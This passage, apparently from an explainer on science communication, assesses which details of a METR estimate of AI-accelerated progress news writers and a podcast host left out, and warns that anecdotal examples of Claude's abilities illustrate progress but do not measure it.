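| The separate statistical result and its confidence interval | Readers cannot tell which part METR calculated and which part is its overall judgement |
| The lower figure of 1.4 when other developers' models are included | Readers cannot see that the result depends partly on which models METR counts |
| The start of the comparison period, March 2024 | Progress may have been unusually slow then, which would make the later speed-up look larger |
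| The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Readers learn only that AI was probably the main cause |
| The name of the index | An interested reader cannot look up how it works |

Leaving out the 80% is probably an improvement, because many readers would mistake such a precise figure for a measurement. The most serious omission is the lower figure of 1.4. If there is room for one more sentence, the evaluator should add that the speed-up looks smaller when other companies' models are included.

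Rodriguez wrote a livelier version for podcast listeners. She kept METR's range and limited the finding to tasks "that we can easily measure", details that would have helped the readers of several news agencies. To illustrate progress, she described how Claude went from a chatbot that could not process a photo in late 2023 to a system that could build an entire app on its own in late 2025. Her example from a year later was AI's help in settling an 87-year-old mathematical problem.

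Examples like these help people picture progress, but METR did not use them to measure it. Nobody can say how many points on Anthropic's index separate a chatbot from an app builder, and a sceptic could choose less impressive examples from the same years. A writer who uses such examples should say that they are illustrations and that the estimate comes from test scores.
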